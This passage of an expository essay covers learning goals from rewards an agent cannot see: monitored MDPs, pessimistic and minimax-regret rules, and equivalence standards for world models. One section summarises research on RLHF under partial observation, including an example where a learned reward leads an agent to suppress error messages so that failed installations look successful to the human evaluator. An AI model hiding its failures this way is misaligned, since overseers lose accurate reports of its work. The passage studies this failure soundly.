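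If the robot spills water while its owner is out, nobody scolds it, and the floor may dry before she returns. Spilling is still bad, because the environment's reward doesn't depend on the monitor. The robot can learn that spilling is bad from the spills she saw. But everything the robot will ever see fits equally well with the hypothesis that spills are bad only when the owner is watching. The model rules out this hypothesis by assumption, just as the agent with the red and blue envelopes assumed that sealed envelopes resemble opened ones.

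Parisi and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the best policy if every combined state of environment and monitor is reachable from every other, endless exploration eventually reveals every reward, and the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. They then tested five learning rules on a nine-cell grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. Each step of monitoring subtracted 0.2 from the agent's reward. In the "simple" version, the agent could ask for monitoring at any step. The "penalty" version added cells with a reward of −10. The "button" version kept these cells, but the agent had to go to a button to switch monitoring on or off.

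| Treatment of a reward the agent doesn't see | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| Learn nothing from that step | fails | fails | fails |
| Estimate environment and monitor values separately, and maximize their sum | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Estimate them separately, and put the environment first | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Predict it from rewards seen earlier | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

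Each rule reached the same result in all 100 runs of 10,000 steps. The agent in the first row effectively had an observation-based utility. It walked across the penalty cells with monitoring off and asked for monitoring just before reaching the goal. The agent in the last row kept an average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each cell, and used that average whenever the monitor showed nothing. Parisi and colleagues found that an agent that always saw its rewards learned up to twice as fast.

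Getting an agent to check its rewards can be difficult. A common method is to have it assume that anything it hasn't tried is excellent. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a case where this fails. An agent must press a button before it can see what a small coin and a large coin are worth. Because it assumes both coins are equally good, it takes the small one, which is nearer, and never presses the button.

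### Assuming the worst about what never shows

If an agent can never observe some rewards, no method can guarantee the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) instead considers all the environments that match everything the agent could observe and differ only in the rewards it can't. The agent should follow the policy that is best in the environment where each of those rewards has its lowest possible value.

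In one illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. It takes the gold, even if the chest is there.

An agent that is pessimistic from the start would never discover which rewards it could have seen. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have their agent alternate between seeking out rewards it has never seen in some episodes and assuming the worst about them in others. They prove that, with high probability, the agent comes close to the pessimistic target on all but a limited number of steps. That number is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. Their method beat the previous best in 43 of 48 benchmarks and roughly tied in the other five.

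This shows that an agent can learn to be cautious, but not that caution is right. In the main test of never-visible rewards, the hidden rewards were −10, the lowest possible value, so the pessimistic assumption happened to be true.

The rule works less well for the ship. With the same utilities as before, launching is worth 990 if the ship survives the crossing and −10 if it vanishes, so going by the worst case means staying at home. Another rule is to minimize the largest possible regret. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines this as the largest shortfall from the best policy in any environment on a given list.

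| Choice | Utility if the ship survives | Utility if it vanishes | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 990 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 990 |

Under this rule, the agent should launch. Neither rule uses the probability that the ship survives, but the designer still has to choose between them and decide which possibilities to include. No observation can show whether these choices were right.

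Neither rule solves Example 1. Choosing plus and minus with equal probability guarantees an expected 0.5 per step in both worlds, and no policy guarantees more, but this policy still has a regret of 0.5 per step. If we also allow that both actions may be worth 0, every policy has the same worst case, so pessimism doesn't rank any policy above another.

### Learning from people who see only part of what happened

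An agent can also see the state of the world perfectly but lack evidence about its goal. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. Here, the person sees only a log of what happened. She forms beliefs about the events behind each log and is more likely to choose the log with the higher expected total reward.

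With unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of her beliefs, the learner can work out only these expected totals, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that her choices fail to distinguish two ways of scoring outcomes, each a sum of rewards for individual states, exactly when the difference between the scores, averaged over her beliefs, is the same constant for every log. They call what remains undetermined the "ambiguity".

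In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for installing a graphics driver and may then try to install a software package called CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts another 1. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors.

Suppose the person who sees a successful log thinks it equally likely that error messages were on or off. Her choices reveal only that success is worth 10 on average. They fit the true reward, but also a reward of 0 for success with error messages on and 20 for success with them off. If installation succeeds half the time, the two rewards recommend different plans:

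| Plan | Value under the true reward | Value under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | 1 |
| Install CUDA with error messages on | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Install CUDA with error messages off | 3 | 8 |

A learner that settled on the alternative reward would hide its errors, and comparing more logs would not correct it. Both rewards fit all the evidence, as the worlds in Example 1 do, but here someone could get better evidence by reading the agent's commands. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining partial views, which are easier to obtain, with some full ones.

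A learner can sometimes infer the value of a hidden outcome. In the second example, a silent success produces the same log as not trying, but the person's choices still determine the scores up to a constant. The value of not trying also affects the scores of other logs that have only one explanation, so the learner can work out the value of a silent success by subtraction.

Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of these examples. A learner that ignored the person's limited view never found the best policy. A learner that took her beliefs into account found it in three of the four, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because ambiguity remained.

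### Is an unlearnable goal defective?

Kosoy argues that a goal should come with some assurance that an agent can learn to achieve it. She considers requiring only that an agent maximize expected utility under its prior. She finds this too weak, because it guarantees nothing in any particular environment, and also too strong, because the calculation is intractable.

Defenders of such goals can reply that regret measures what an agent knows, not whether its goal makes sense. A goal can be unlearnable even when the agent sees its rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between two identical doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 at every step, and the other to a room with a reward of 0. If each door is equally likely to be the better one, the agent's regret is 0.5 per step, the same as in Example 1, but nobody would call its goal defective. Kosoy's theorem excludes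 this case by assuming there are no traps.

The comparison is good but imperfect. The agent that goes through a door finds out which room it is in, and a designer could tell a second agent what happened to the first. Nobody can pass on such a lesson about the ship, so every later agent has to rely on its prior as much as the first one did. Kosoy sees this as a reason not to give an agent the goal, while for someone who cares about the colonists it is a reason to choose the prior carefully.

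## How finely must an agent describe the world to hold each goal?

A well-chosen prior doesn't help an agent whose description of the world leaves out what the agent cares about. For example, an agent that cares about when a coin lands needs a model with a state in which the coin hasn't landed yet. A finer description lets an agent hold more goals, but it also contains more that the agent can't check by observation.

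Interaction equivalence and bisimulation are two standards for deciding when two models count as equivalent. A standard is too coarse for a goal if it counts two models as equivalent but the goal has a different expected value in each. Castro and colleagues worked out when the two standards agree, and Armstrong defined a third. Neither paper covers which goals need which standard. The sorting of goals below, and the supporting arguments about coins and lamps, apply their results to that question.

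### When the two standards agree

Two states are trace-equivalent if every fixed sequence of actions, taken from either state, gives the same probability for everything the agent could record along the way. How trace equivalence relates to bisimulation depends on what the agent records.

Castro and colleagues begin with an agent that sees exactly which state it is in and records the state's name along with each reward. Trace equivalence, which compares the probabilities of these records, is then stricter than bisimulation, which compares only rewards and the probabilities of moving into matched states. They show the difference with an example that has four states, one action and a reward of 1 at every step. State *s* moves to *t* or *t′* with equal probability, while *s′* always moves to *t′*. Bisimulation matches *t* and *t′* because they produce the same rewards forever, so it also matches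 *s* and *s′*. But *s* and *s′* are not trace equivalent, because the record "reward 1, then state *t*" has probability ½ from *s* and 0 from *s′*.

Some goals depend on names such as serial numbers. Two banknotes with different serial numbers buy the same things, but a collector may want a particular one and can see which one she has. A description that merges bisimilar states by ignoring serial numbers cannot express her goal.

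Recording the names of states makes a model harder to simplify, because two identical machines count as different if someone numbered their states differently. Castro and colleagues therefore replace each name with the class of states that have the same immediate rewards. Bisimulation is then stricter, as it was for the early and late coins.

They also show how to get from the looser standard to the stricter one. The procedure groups states by trace equivalence, relabels each state with its class, and compares the traces again, repeating until the classes stop changing. The final classes are those of bisimulation. No fixed number of rounds is enough for every model, so there is a series of standards between the two.

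Castro and colleagues give two definitions of bisimulation for the remaining case, comparing belief states. The strong one requires that matched beliefs still match after the same action and observation. It coincides with trace equivalence because a belief, an action and an observation together determine the next belief.

The weak definition requires only the same odds for the next observation and the same total odds of moving into each class of beliefs. It doesn't require each observation to lead to the same class. Suppose observations 1 and 2 are equally likely from both *s* and *s′*. From *s*, 1 leads to observation 3, and 2 leads to 4. From *s′*, 1 leads to 4, and 2 leads to 3. In both cases the next belief is equally likely to predict 3 or 4, so the weak definition matches *s* and *s′*, although an agent that sees 1 and then 3 knows it didn't start in *s′*.

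| What the comparison covers | Trace equivalence implies bisimulation | Bisimulation implies trace equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| States whose names the agent sees | yes | no |
| States known only by their reward class | no | yes |
| Belief states, strong definition | yes | yes |
| Belief states, weak definition | yes | no |

The coin machine belongs with the second row. Its states are hidden, and matched states must give the same observations.

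An agent that cares about only some of its observations can't ignore the rest. *On Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Precup and Panangaden, 2011) distinguishes the data an agent uses to update its beliefs from the observations it is interested in. In one example, the agent is interested in a number that is 0 or 1. From one starting state, chance first picks which of two actions will produce 1s, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent can see the pick before it acts. From the other, chance operates only after the agent has acted. Any fixed sequence of actions gives the same probabilities for the numbers from both states. But an agent that uses its data always gets 1s from the first state and gets them only 60 percent of the time from the second. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the two states are worth 9 and 5.4. Interaction equivalence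 distinguishes the two states because it compares complete histories.

### Moving all the chance to the start

Armstrong calls two models equivalent for *m* turns if no single agent could tell them apart in that time. This is interaction equivalence over a limited number of turns. For his stricter standard, counterfactual equivalence, he imagines several agents that share the same world and make different choices in it.

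He defines an "environment policy" to explain what it means for agents to share a world. An environment policy settles every chance outcome in a model in advance. It picks the starting state, the state that follows each combination of state, action and turn, and the observation that each state gives at each turn. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of these picks. Two models are counterfactually equivalent if, for any group of agents sharing one environment policy, the joint probabilities of their histories are the same in both models.

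Counterfactual equivalence implies ordinary equivalence, because a group can consist of one agent. The reverse does not hold for the pair of models from his technical note, in which each of two actions has two possible results. In the first model, chance operates separately for each action, so there are four environment policies with probability ¼ each. In the second, a hidden starting state determines both results, so there are only two policies, with probability ½ each. Under the first model, two agents that take different actions could compare results and find a combination that the second model rules out.

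Armstrong's theorem that all the randomness can be moved into the starting state holds even under this stricter standard. In the proof, each new state consists of an old state, an environment policy and the turn number. The environment policy is chosen at random at the start, and everything afterwards follows from it and the agent's actions. This construction produces far more states than necessary. For one model with five states, it produces 488,281,250, although eight would be enough.

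Applied to the coin machine, the construction changes the late coin into a kind of early coin. In the late-coin model, chance operates only at step 2, when the machine leaves the undecided state U. The construction picks a result separately for each possible second call, which gives four equally likely starting states:

| Starting state | Screen after a second call of "heads" | Screen after a second call of "tails" |
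|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads |
| 2 | heads | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | tails | tails |

Whatever the agent calls, two of the four states lead to heads, so the probability is still ½. The result is now fixed before the agent's first call, although it may depend on the second.

If we keep only states 1 and 4 and give each a probability of ½, the coin lands the same way whatever the agent calls. This is the early-coin model, except that the toss happens just before step 1 instead of at step 1. A single agent can't distinguish this version from the one with four starting states. Two agents could if their second calls differed, because they would see different faces half the time with four starting states and never with two.

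In a deterministic model, an agent can learn only about the starting state. Every environment has a deterministic model for any finite number of turns, so no history can be evidence that anything is still undecided.

### Goals for which interaction equivalence is enough

Consider the goal that the screen shows heads. The reward in each hidden state is the probability of heads on the next screen, which is an affine function of the instrumental state. After a history *h*, the agent averages this reward over the states it might be in. Because the reward is affine, the average of the rewards is the reward of the average:

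Σₛ P(s | h) · R(I(s)) = R( Σₛ P(s | h) · I(s) )

The mixture inside the brackets on the right is the agent's prediction of everything it could observe from now on. All models of an environment give the same prediction after *h*, and therefore the same expected reward. This is why this goal's expected reward was 0.5 for both the early and late coins.

The same argument covers every instrumental reward, and it has a converse. Suppose a reward *R* on instrumental states gives the mixture *p*μ + (1 − *p*)ν a value other than *p* *R*(μ) + (1 − *p*) *R*(ν). We can then build two models that begin with a blank screen. In the first, the first step leads to a state with instrumental state μ with probability *p*, and otherwise to one with instrumental state ν. In the second, it always leads to a single state whose instrumental state is the mixture. The models are interaction-equivalent, but the expected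 value of *R* after that step differs between them.

Among rewards on instrumental states, then, interaction equivalence is enough for the affine ones and for no others.

### Wanting the result to be settled

Now suppose the agent wants the result to be already settled while the screen is blank, but doesn't mind which face comes up. Its reward is 1 in H, 1 in T and 0 in U.

This reward isn't affine. U has the instrumental state ½ · I(H) + ½ · I(T), so an affine reward would have to give U ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1. The expected reward at the blank step is 1 in the early-coin model and 0 in the late-coin model, although the two models are interaction-equivalent.

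An agent could choose between the coins for this reason alone. Suppose a left button starts an early-coin machine and a right button starts a late-coin machine. Pressing the left button subtracts 0.1 from the agent's utility, and the screens that follow have the same odds whichever button it presses. An agent that wants heads presses the right button, because the left one adds nothing it cares about. An agent that wants the result settled presses the left button, because that is worth 0.9 to it and the right one is worth 0.

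The agent can't learn from the screens which button starts which machine, so its choice depends on the probabilities it started with. If it is 80 percent sure that the left button starts the early coin, pressing left is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and pressing right is worth 0.2.

Bisimulation is fine enough for this goal. Bisimilar states always have the same instrumental state, so the result is settled in both or in neither, and bisimilar models have the same probability of being in each class of states at each step. Logic offers another way to see this. *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains* (Baier, Katoen and colleagues, 2005) characterizes bisimulation by a formal language for statements about probabilities over time. Such a language can express "settled" as the statement that the next screen is either certain to show heads or certain to show tails, which is true in H and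 T and false in U.

An agent that could copy the machine would be able to test for the difference. Suppose it makes a copy while the screen is blank and then runs both machines. If the coin has already landed, the two screens always agree. If it hasn't, each copy tosses its own coin and they agree half the time. Let *x* be the probability of heads from the current state. The chance that the screens agree is x² + (1 − x)², so a score of 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement has an expected value of

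2 · [x² + (1 − x)²] − 1 = (2x − 1)²

This is 1 in H and T and 0 in U, which is exactly the reward for a settled result. It contains a square because the test uses the state twice. An experiment on a single machine uses the state once, so its expected score is always affine.

Each additional power of this kind makes it possible to test a finer standard. *The Linear Time* (van Glabbeek, 1990) compares eleven ways of deciding whether two processes are the same, and motivates them with experiments in which someone pushes buttons on a machine.

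### Bisimulation is more than this goal needs

Bisimulation separates some models that are equally good for an agent that wants the result settled. For example, two machines might each have a screen that stays blank for two steps and shows a coin's face at step 3. In both, the coin lands at step 2 half the time and at step 3 otherwise. The first machine fixes the landing time at step 1, while the second doesn't fix it until step 2.

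In both machines, the result is unsettled at step 1 and settled with probability ½ at step 2, so an agent that wants a settled result expects the same reward from either. But the machines are not bisimilar. After step 1, the first machine is either in a state where the coin is certain to land next or in one where it is certain not to. The second is in a state where the coin may or may not land next, which matches neither of the first machine's states.

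The goal of a settled result needs only one round beyond trace equivalence in Castro and colleagues' procedure. A more intricate goal, that the coin's landing time is already settled, does separate these two machines and needs another round. There is no limit to the number of goals of this kind, and bisimulation is the standard that covers them all.

### Is it confused to care when a matter was settled?

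*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* rejects every reward of this kind, because no experiment can distinguish a mixture of two instrumental states from a lottery between them.

The argument's conclusion doesn't follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms alone. An agent that assigns 1 to H, 1 to T and 0 to U, and maximizes the expected value, satisfies all of them. It values a lottery between H and T at 1, as the axioms require, but doesn't regard U as such a lottery. To call the agent irrational, one must also assume that outcomes no experiment can distinguish have the same value, which is the point in dispute.

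Philosophers disagree about a related question, whether chances can matter for their own sake. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) examine a thesis they call Chance Neutrality: once you know whether something happened, you should not care how likely it was. The agent that wants the coin settled violates this thesis because, even after seeing heads, it prefers that the chance of heads was already 1 while the screen was blank.

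They give two examples of people who violate Chance Neutrality but seem reasonable. Ann is a mountain climber who doesn't want to be injured but thinks a climb without danger is hardly worth doing. Bob doesn't particularly want the watch his father plans to give his sibling, but he is outraged that he has no chance of getting it. When his father tosses a coin for it instead, Bob is satisfied.

The philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle says that anyone who knows the objective chance of an event should be exactly that confident in it. Stefánsson and Bradley also prove that this principle and Chance Neutrality together imply that the value of a lottery must be the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities. They argue that rationality requires the Principal Principle but does not require people to value lotteries this way, so it can't require Chance Neutrality either.

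A defender of Chance Neutrality can try to save it by describing the outcomes more finely. On this account, Bob wants fair treatment, and "no watch, fairly" is a different outcome from "no watch, unfairly". Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the treatment is fair only because Bob had a chance, so the new description puts the chance back into the outcome. If people could redescribe outcomes whenever they liked, no behavior would violate a principle of rationality. Stefánsson and Bradley prefer to make the chances an explicit part of every outcome. For an artificial agent, that means giving its model states that record what the chances are. This is the finer description that the goal of a settled result requires.

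Bob's case doesn't quite address the question of timing, since an early toss and a late toss both give him an even chance, but a case with a promise does. Suppose Bob's father promises on Monday not to settle the matter before Friday, but secretly tosses the coin on Monday night and reveals the result on Friday. Bob has the same odds and sees the same things as he would with a Friday toss, but his father has broken the promise, and Bob isn't confused if he minds that.

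However, somebody could have caught the father. If the coin machine had a window, looking in would show heads, tails or a coin still in the air. The prediction for U would then no longer be a mixture of the predictions for H and T, and the agent could use a simple experiment in which it looks and scores 1 if the coin has landed. Wanting the result settled would then be an ordinary instrumental reward. A goal's place in this sorting therefore depends on which actions and observations the agent has. In most everyday cases where people care when something was settled, someone could probably have checked.

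Without any window, there is still a case for caring, though a weaker one. Bradley (2016) argues in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances* that chances of a good thing may have diminishing marginal utility, as money does, which makes people averse to uncertainty about the chances. This would explain why many people prefer to bet on an urn with a known even mix of colors than on one with an unknown mix. Suppose an agent wants heads and values a chance *x* of heads at √x. While the screen is blank, the late coin's chance of heads is certain to be ½, which the agent values at about 0.71. The early coin's chance is equally likely to be 1 or 0, which is worth ½ on average. This agent therefore prefers the late coin, while the one that wants the result settled prefers the early coin.

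One could object that such preferences conflict with the basic role of chance in decisions. Bradley (2025), in *Chance as a guide to life*, defends the rule that, of two actions with the same two possible outcomes, we should choose the one that makes the better outcome more likely. If the only outcomes are "heads shown" and "tails shown", the rule gives no reason to prefer either coin. An agent that counts the time of landing as part of the outcome can accept the rule and still prefer one coin, because the coins no longer have the same outcomes. The objection therefore depends on what an outcome can include.

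### The buried lamp

Suppose a lamp is buried under the coin machine and the agent wants it to be on. Whether the lamp is on or off never affects any screen.

A model can include the lamp by splitting every state into a lit copy and an unlit copy. Bisimulation then merges each pair, because both copies give the same observations and have the same odds of moving into each class of matched states. A machine whose lamp is always on is bisimilar to one whose lamp is always off. The goal has a value of 1 in the first machine and 0 in the second, so even bisimulation is too coarse for this goal.

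The remedy is to label every state "lit" or "unlit" and require matched states to have the same label as well as the same observations. Bisimulation then keeps the copies separate. Castro and colleagues distinguished between data and interests in a 2011 talk, and the lamp is an example of something the agent is interested in but never receives as data. Whoever writes the model has to supply the label, because a method that uses only observations would never add it.

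Such methods can also remove a label that a designer needs. In Baisero and Amato's corridor task, for example, whether the agent is carrying an item affects its rewards but none of its observations. They also describe an extreme case with only one possible observation. Every prediction then has probability 1 whatever the hidden state, so any reward computed from predictions, even by a nonlinear formula, is the same after every history.

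In each of the eight standard problems where predictions couldn't reproduce the reward, the largest error was at least half the size of the largest reward. In one of them, heaven/hell, the best policy had an average return of 1.4, while the policy based on predictions had a return of 0. Baisero and Amato note that compact predictive models, which people value for their efficiency, are the most likely to have this fault. These models are compact because they merge states, and which states they merge doesn't depend on the goal.

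Labels don't help with every goal that bisimulation misses. Suppose the agent sees heads and wants it to be true that the screen would also have shown heads if its first call had been different. In the late-coin model, either first call leads to the undecided state U. Under Armstrong's definition, two agents in the same state that make the same second call get the same result, so this goal is certain to hold. Now split U into two identical copies, one for each first call. The copies are bisimilar, but their results are drawn independently, so the goal holds only half the time. This goal needs counterfactual equivalence, which doesn't help with goals about settled results because it treats the late coin and its deterministic version as equivalent.

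### What can fix the finer description

Data settle part of an agent's description of the world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must make the observations independent once it is known. Under that condition, Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers exactly when each observation alone is enough to work out her variable.

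The second condition is necessary because Bob could use one of the observations as his hidden variable, which would trivially account for the connection. If Alice's variable couldn't be recovered from that observation, Bob's variable wouldn't determine hers. In one of the paper's examples, the observations are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, and the shared variable is the temperature.

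Suppose the observations are the coin machine's screens at steps 2 and 3. Each screen shows which face the coin has, and nothing else connects them. Any agent that explains the connection must therefore have a variable that determines the face. The lamp fails this test because neither screen carries information about it. If Alice is unsure whether her machine has an early or a late coin, the variable for the coin's timing fails for the same reason. She can expect Bob's model to contain the face, but not the lamp or the time of landing.

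Something other than data has to supply these, and one candidate is the agent's prior. Hibbard's agent would choose whichever coin model has the shorter program, so whether an undecided state exists would depend on the programming language. An agent that keeps both models and gives each a weight can at least hold the goal, but its weights will never change.

The designer could also supply the distinctions between states. A label such as "lit" directly expresses what the designer cares about, without implying that the agent discovered it. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, go further and suggest that an agent's states should emerge from its goals. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing reward is no longer a sufficient principle once an agent has to construct its own states, and they propose a second principle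 that concerns how well agent and environment fit together. For the lamp, a label makes "on" and "off" different states, but the agent still needs a probability for each.

Physical theory can supply both the distinction and the odds. An agent that has studied other coins knows roughly how long they take to fall, and one that has dug up other lamps knows how often they are on. Either agent can then apply what it learned to a case it can't check, as the launcher does with the ship beyond the horizon. This is the least arbitrary of the three sources, because other observations could have contradicted the theory.

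It may also give an unwelcome answer, because if the laws of physics are deterministic, the result of every toss was settled long before anyone built the machine. An agent that wants results to be settled would then always have what it wants, and the early and late coins would be equally good. By Armstrong's theorem, no finite run of observations can rule out determinism. A designer who wants the goal to require more than this should probably define it by what a person at the window would see.

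The table shows which standards are fine enough for each goal. "Yes" means that the goal has the same expected value in any two models that match by that standard.

| Goal | Interaction equivalence | Counterfactual equivalence | Bisimulation on observations | Bisimulation with a lamp label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The result is already settled | no | no | yes | yes |
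| It is already settled when the coin will land | no | no | yes | yes |
| A different first call would have led to the same face | no | yes | no | no |
| The buried lamp is on | no | no | no | yes |
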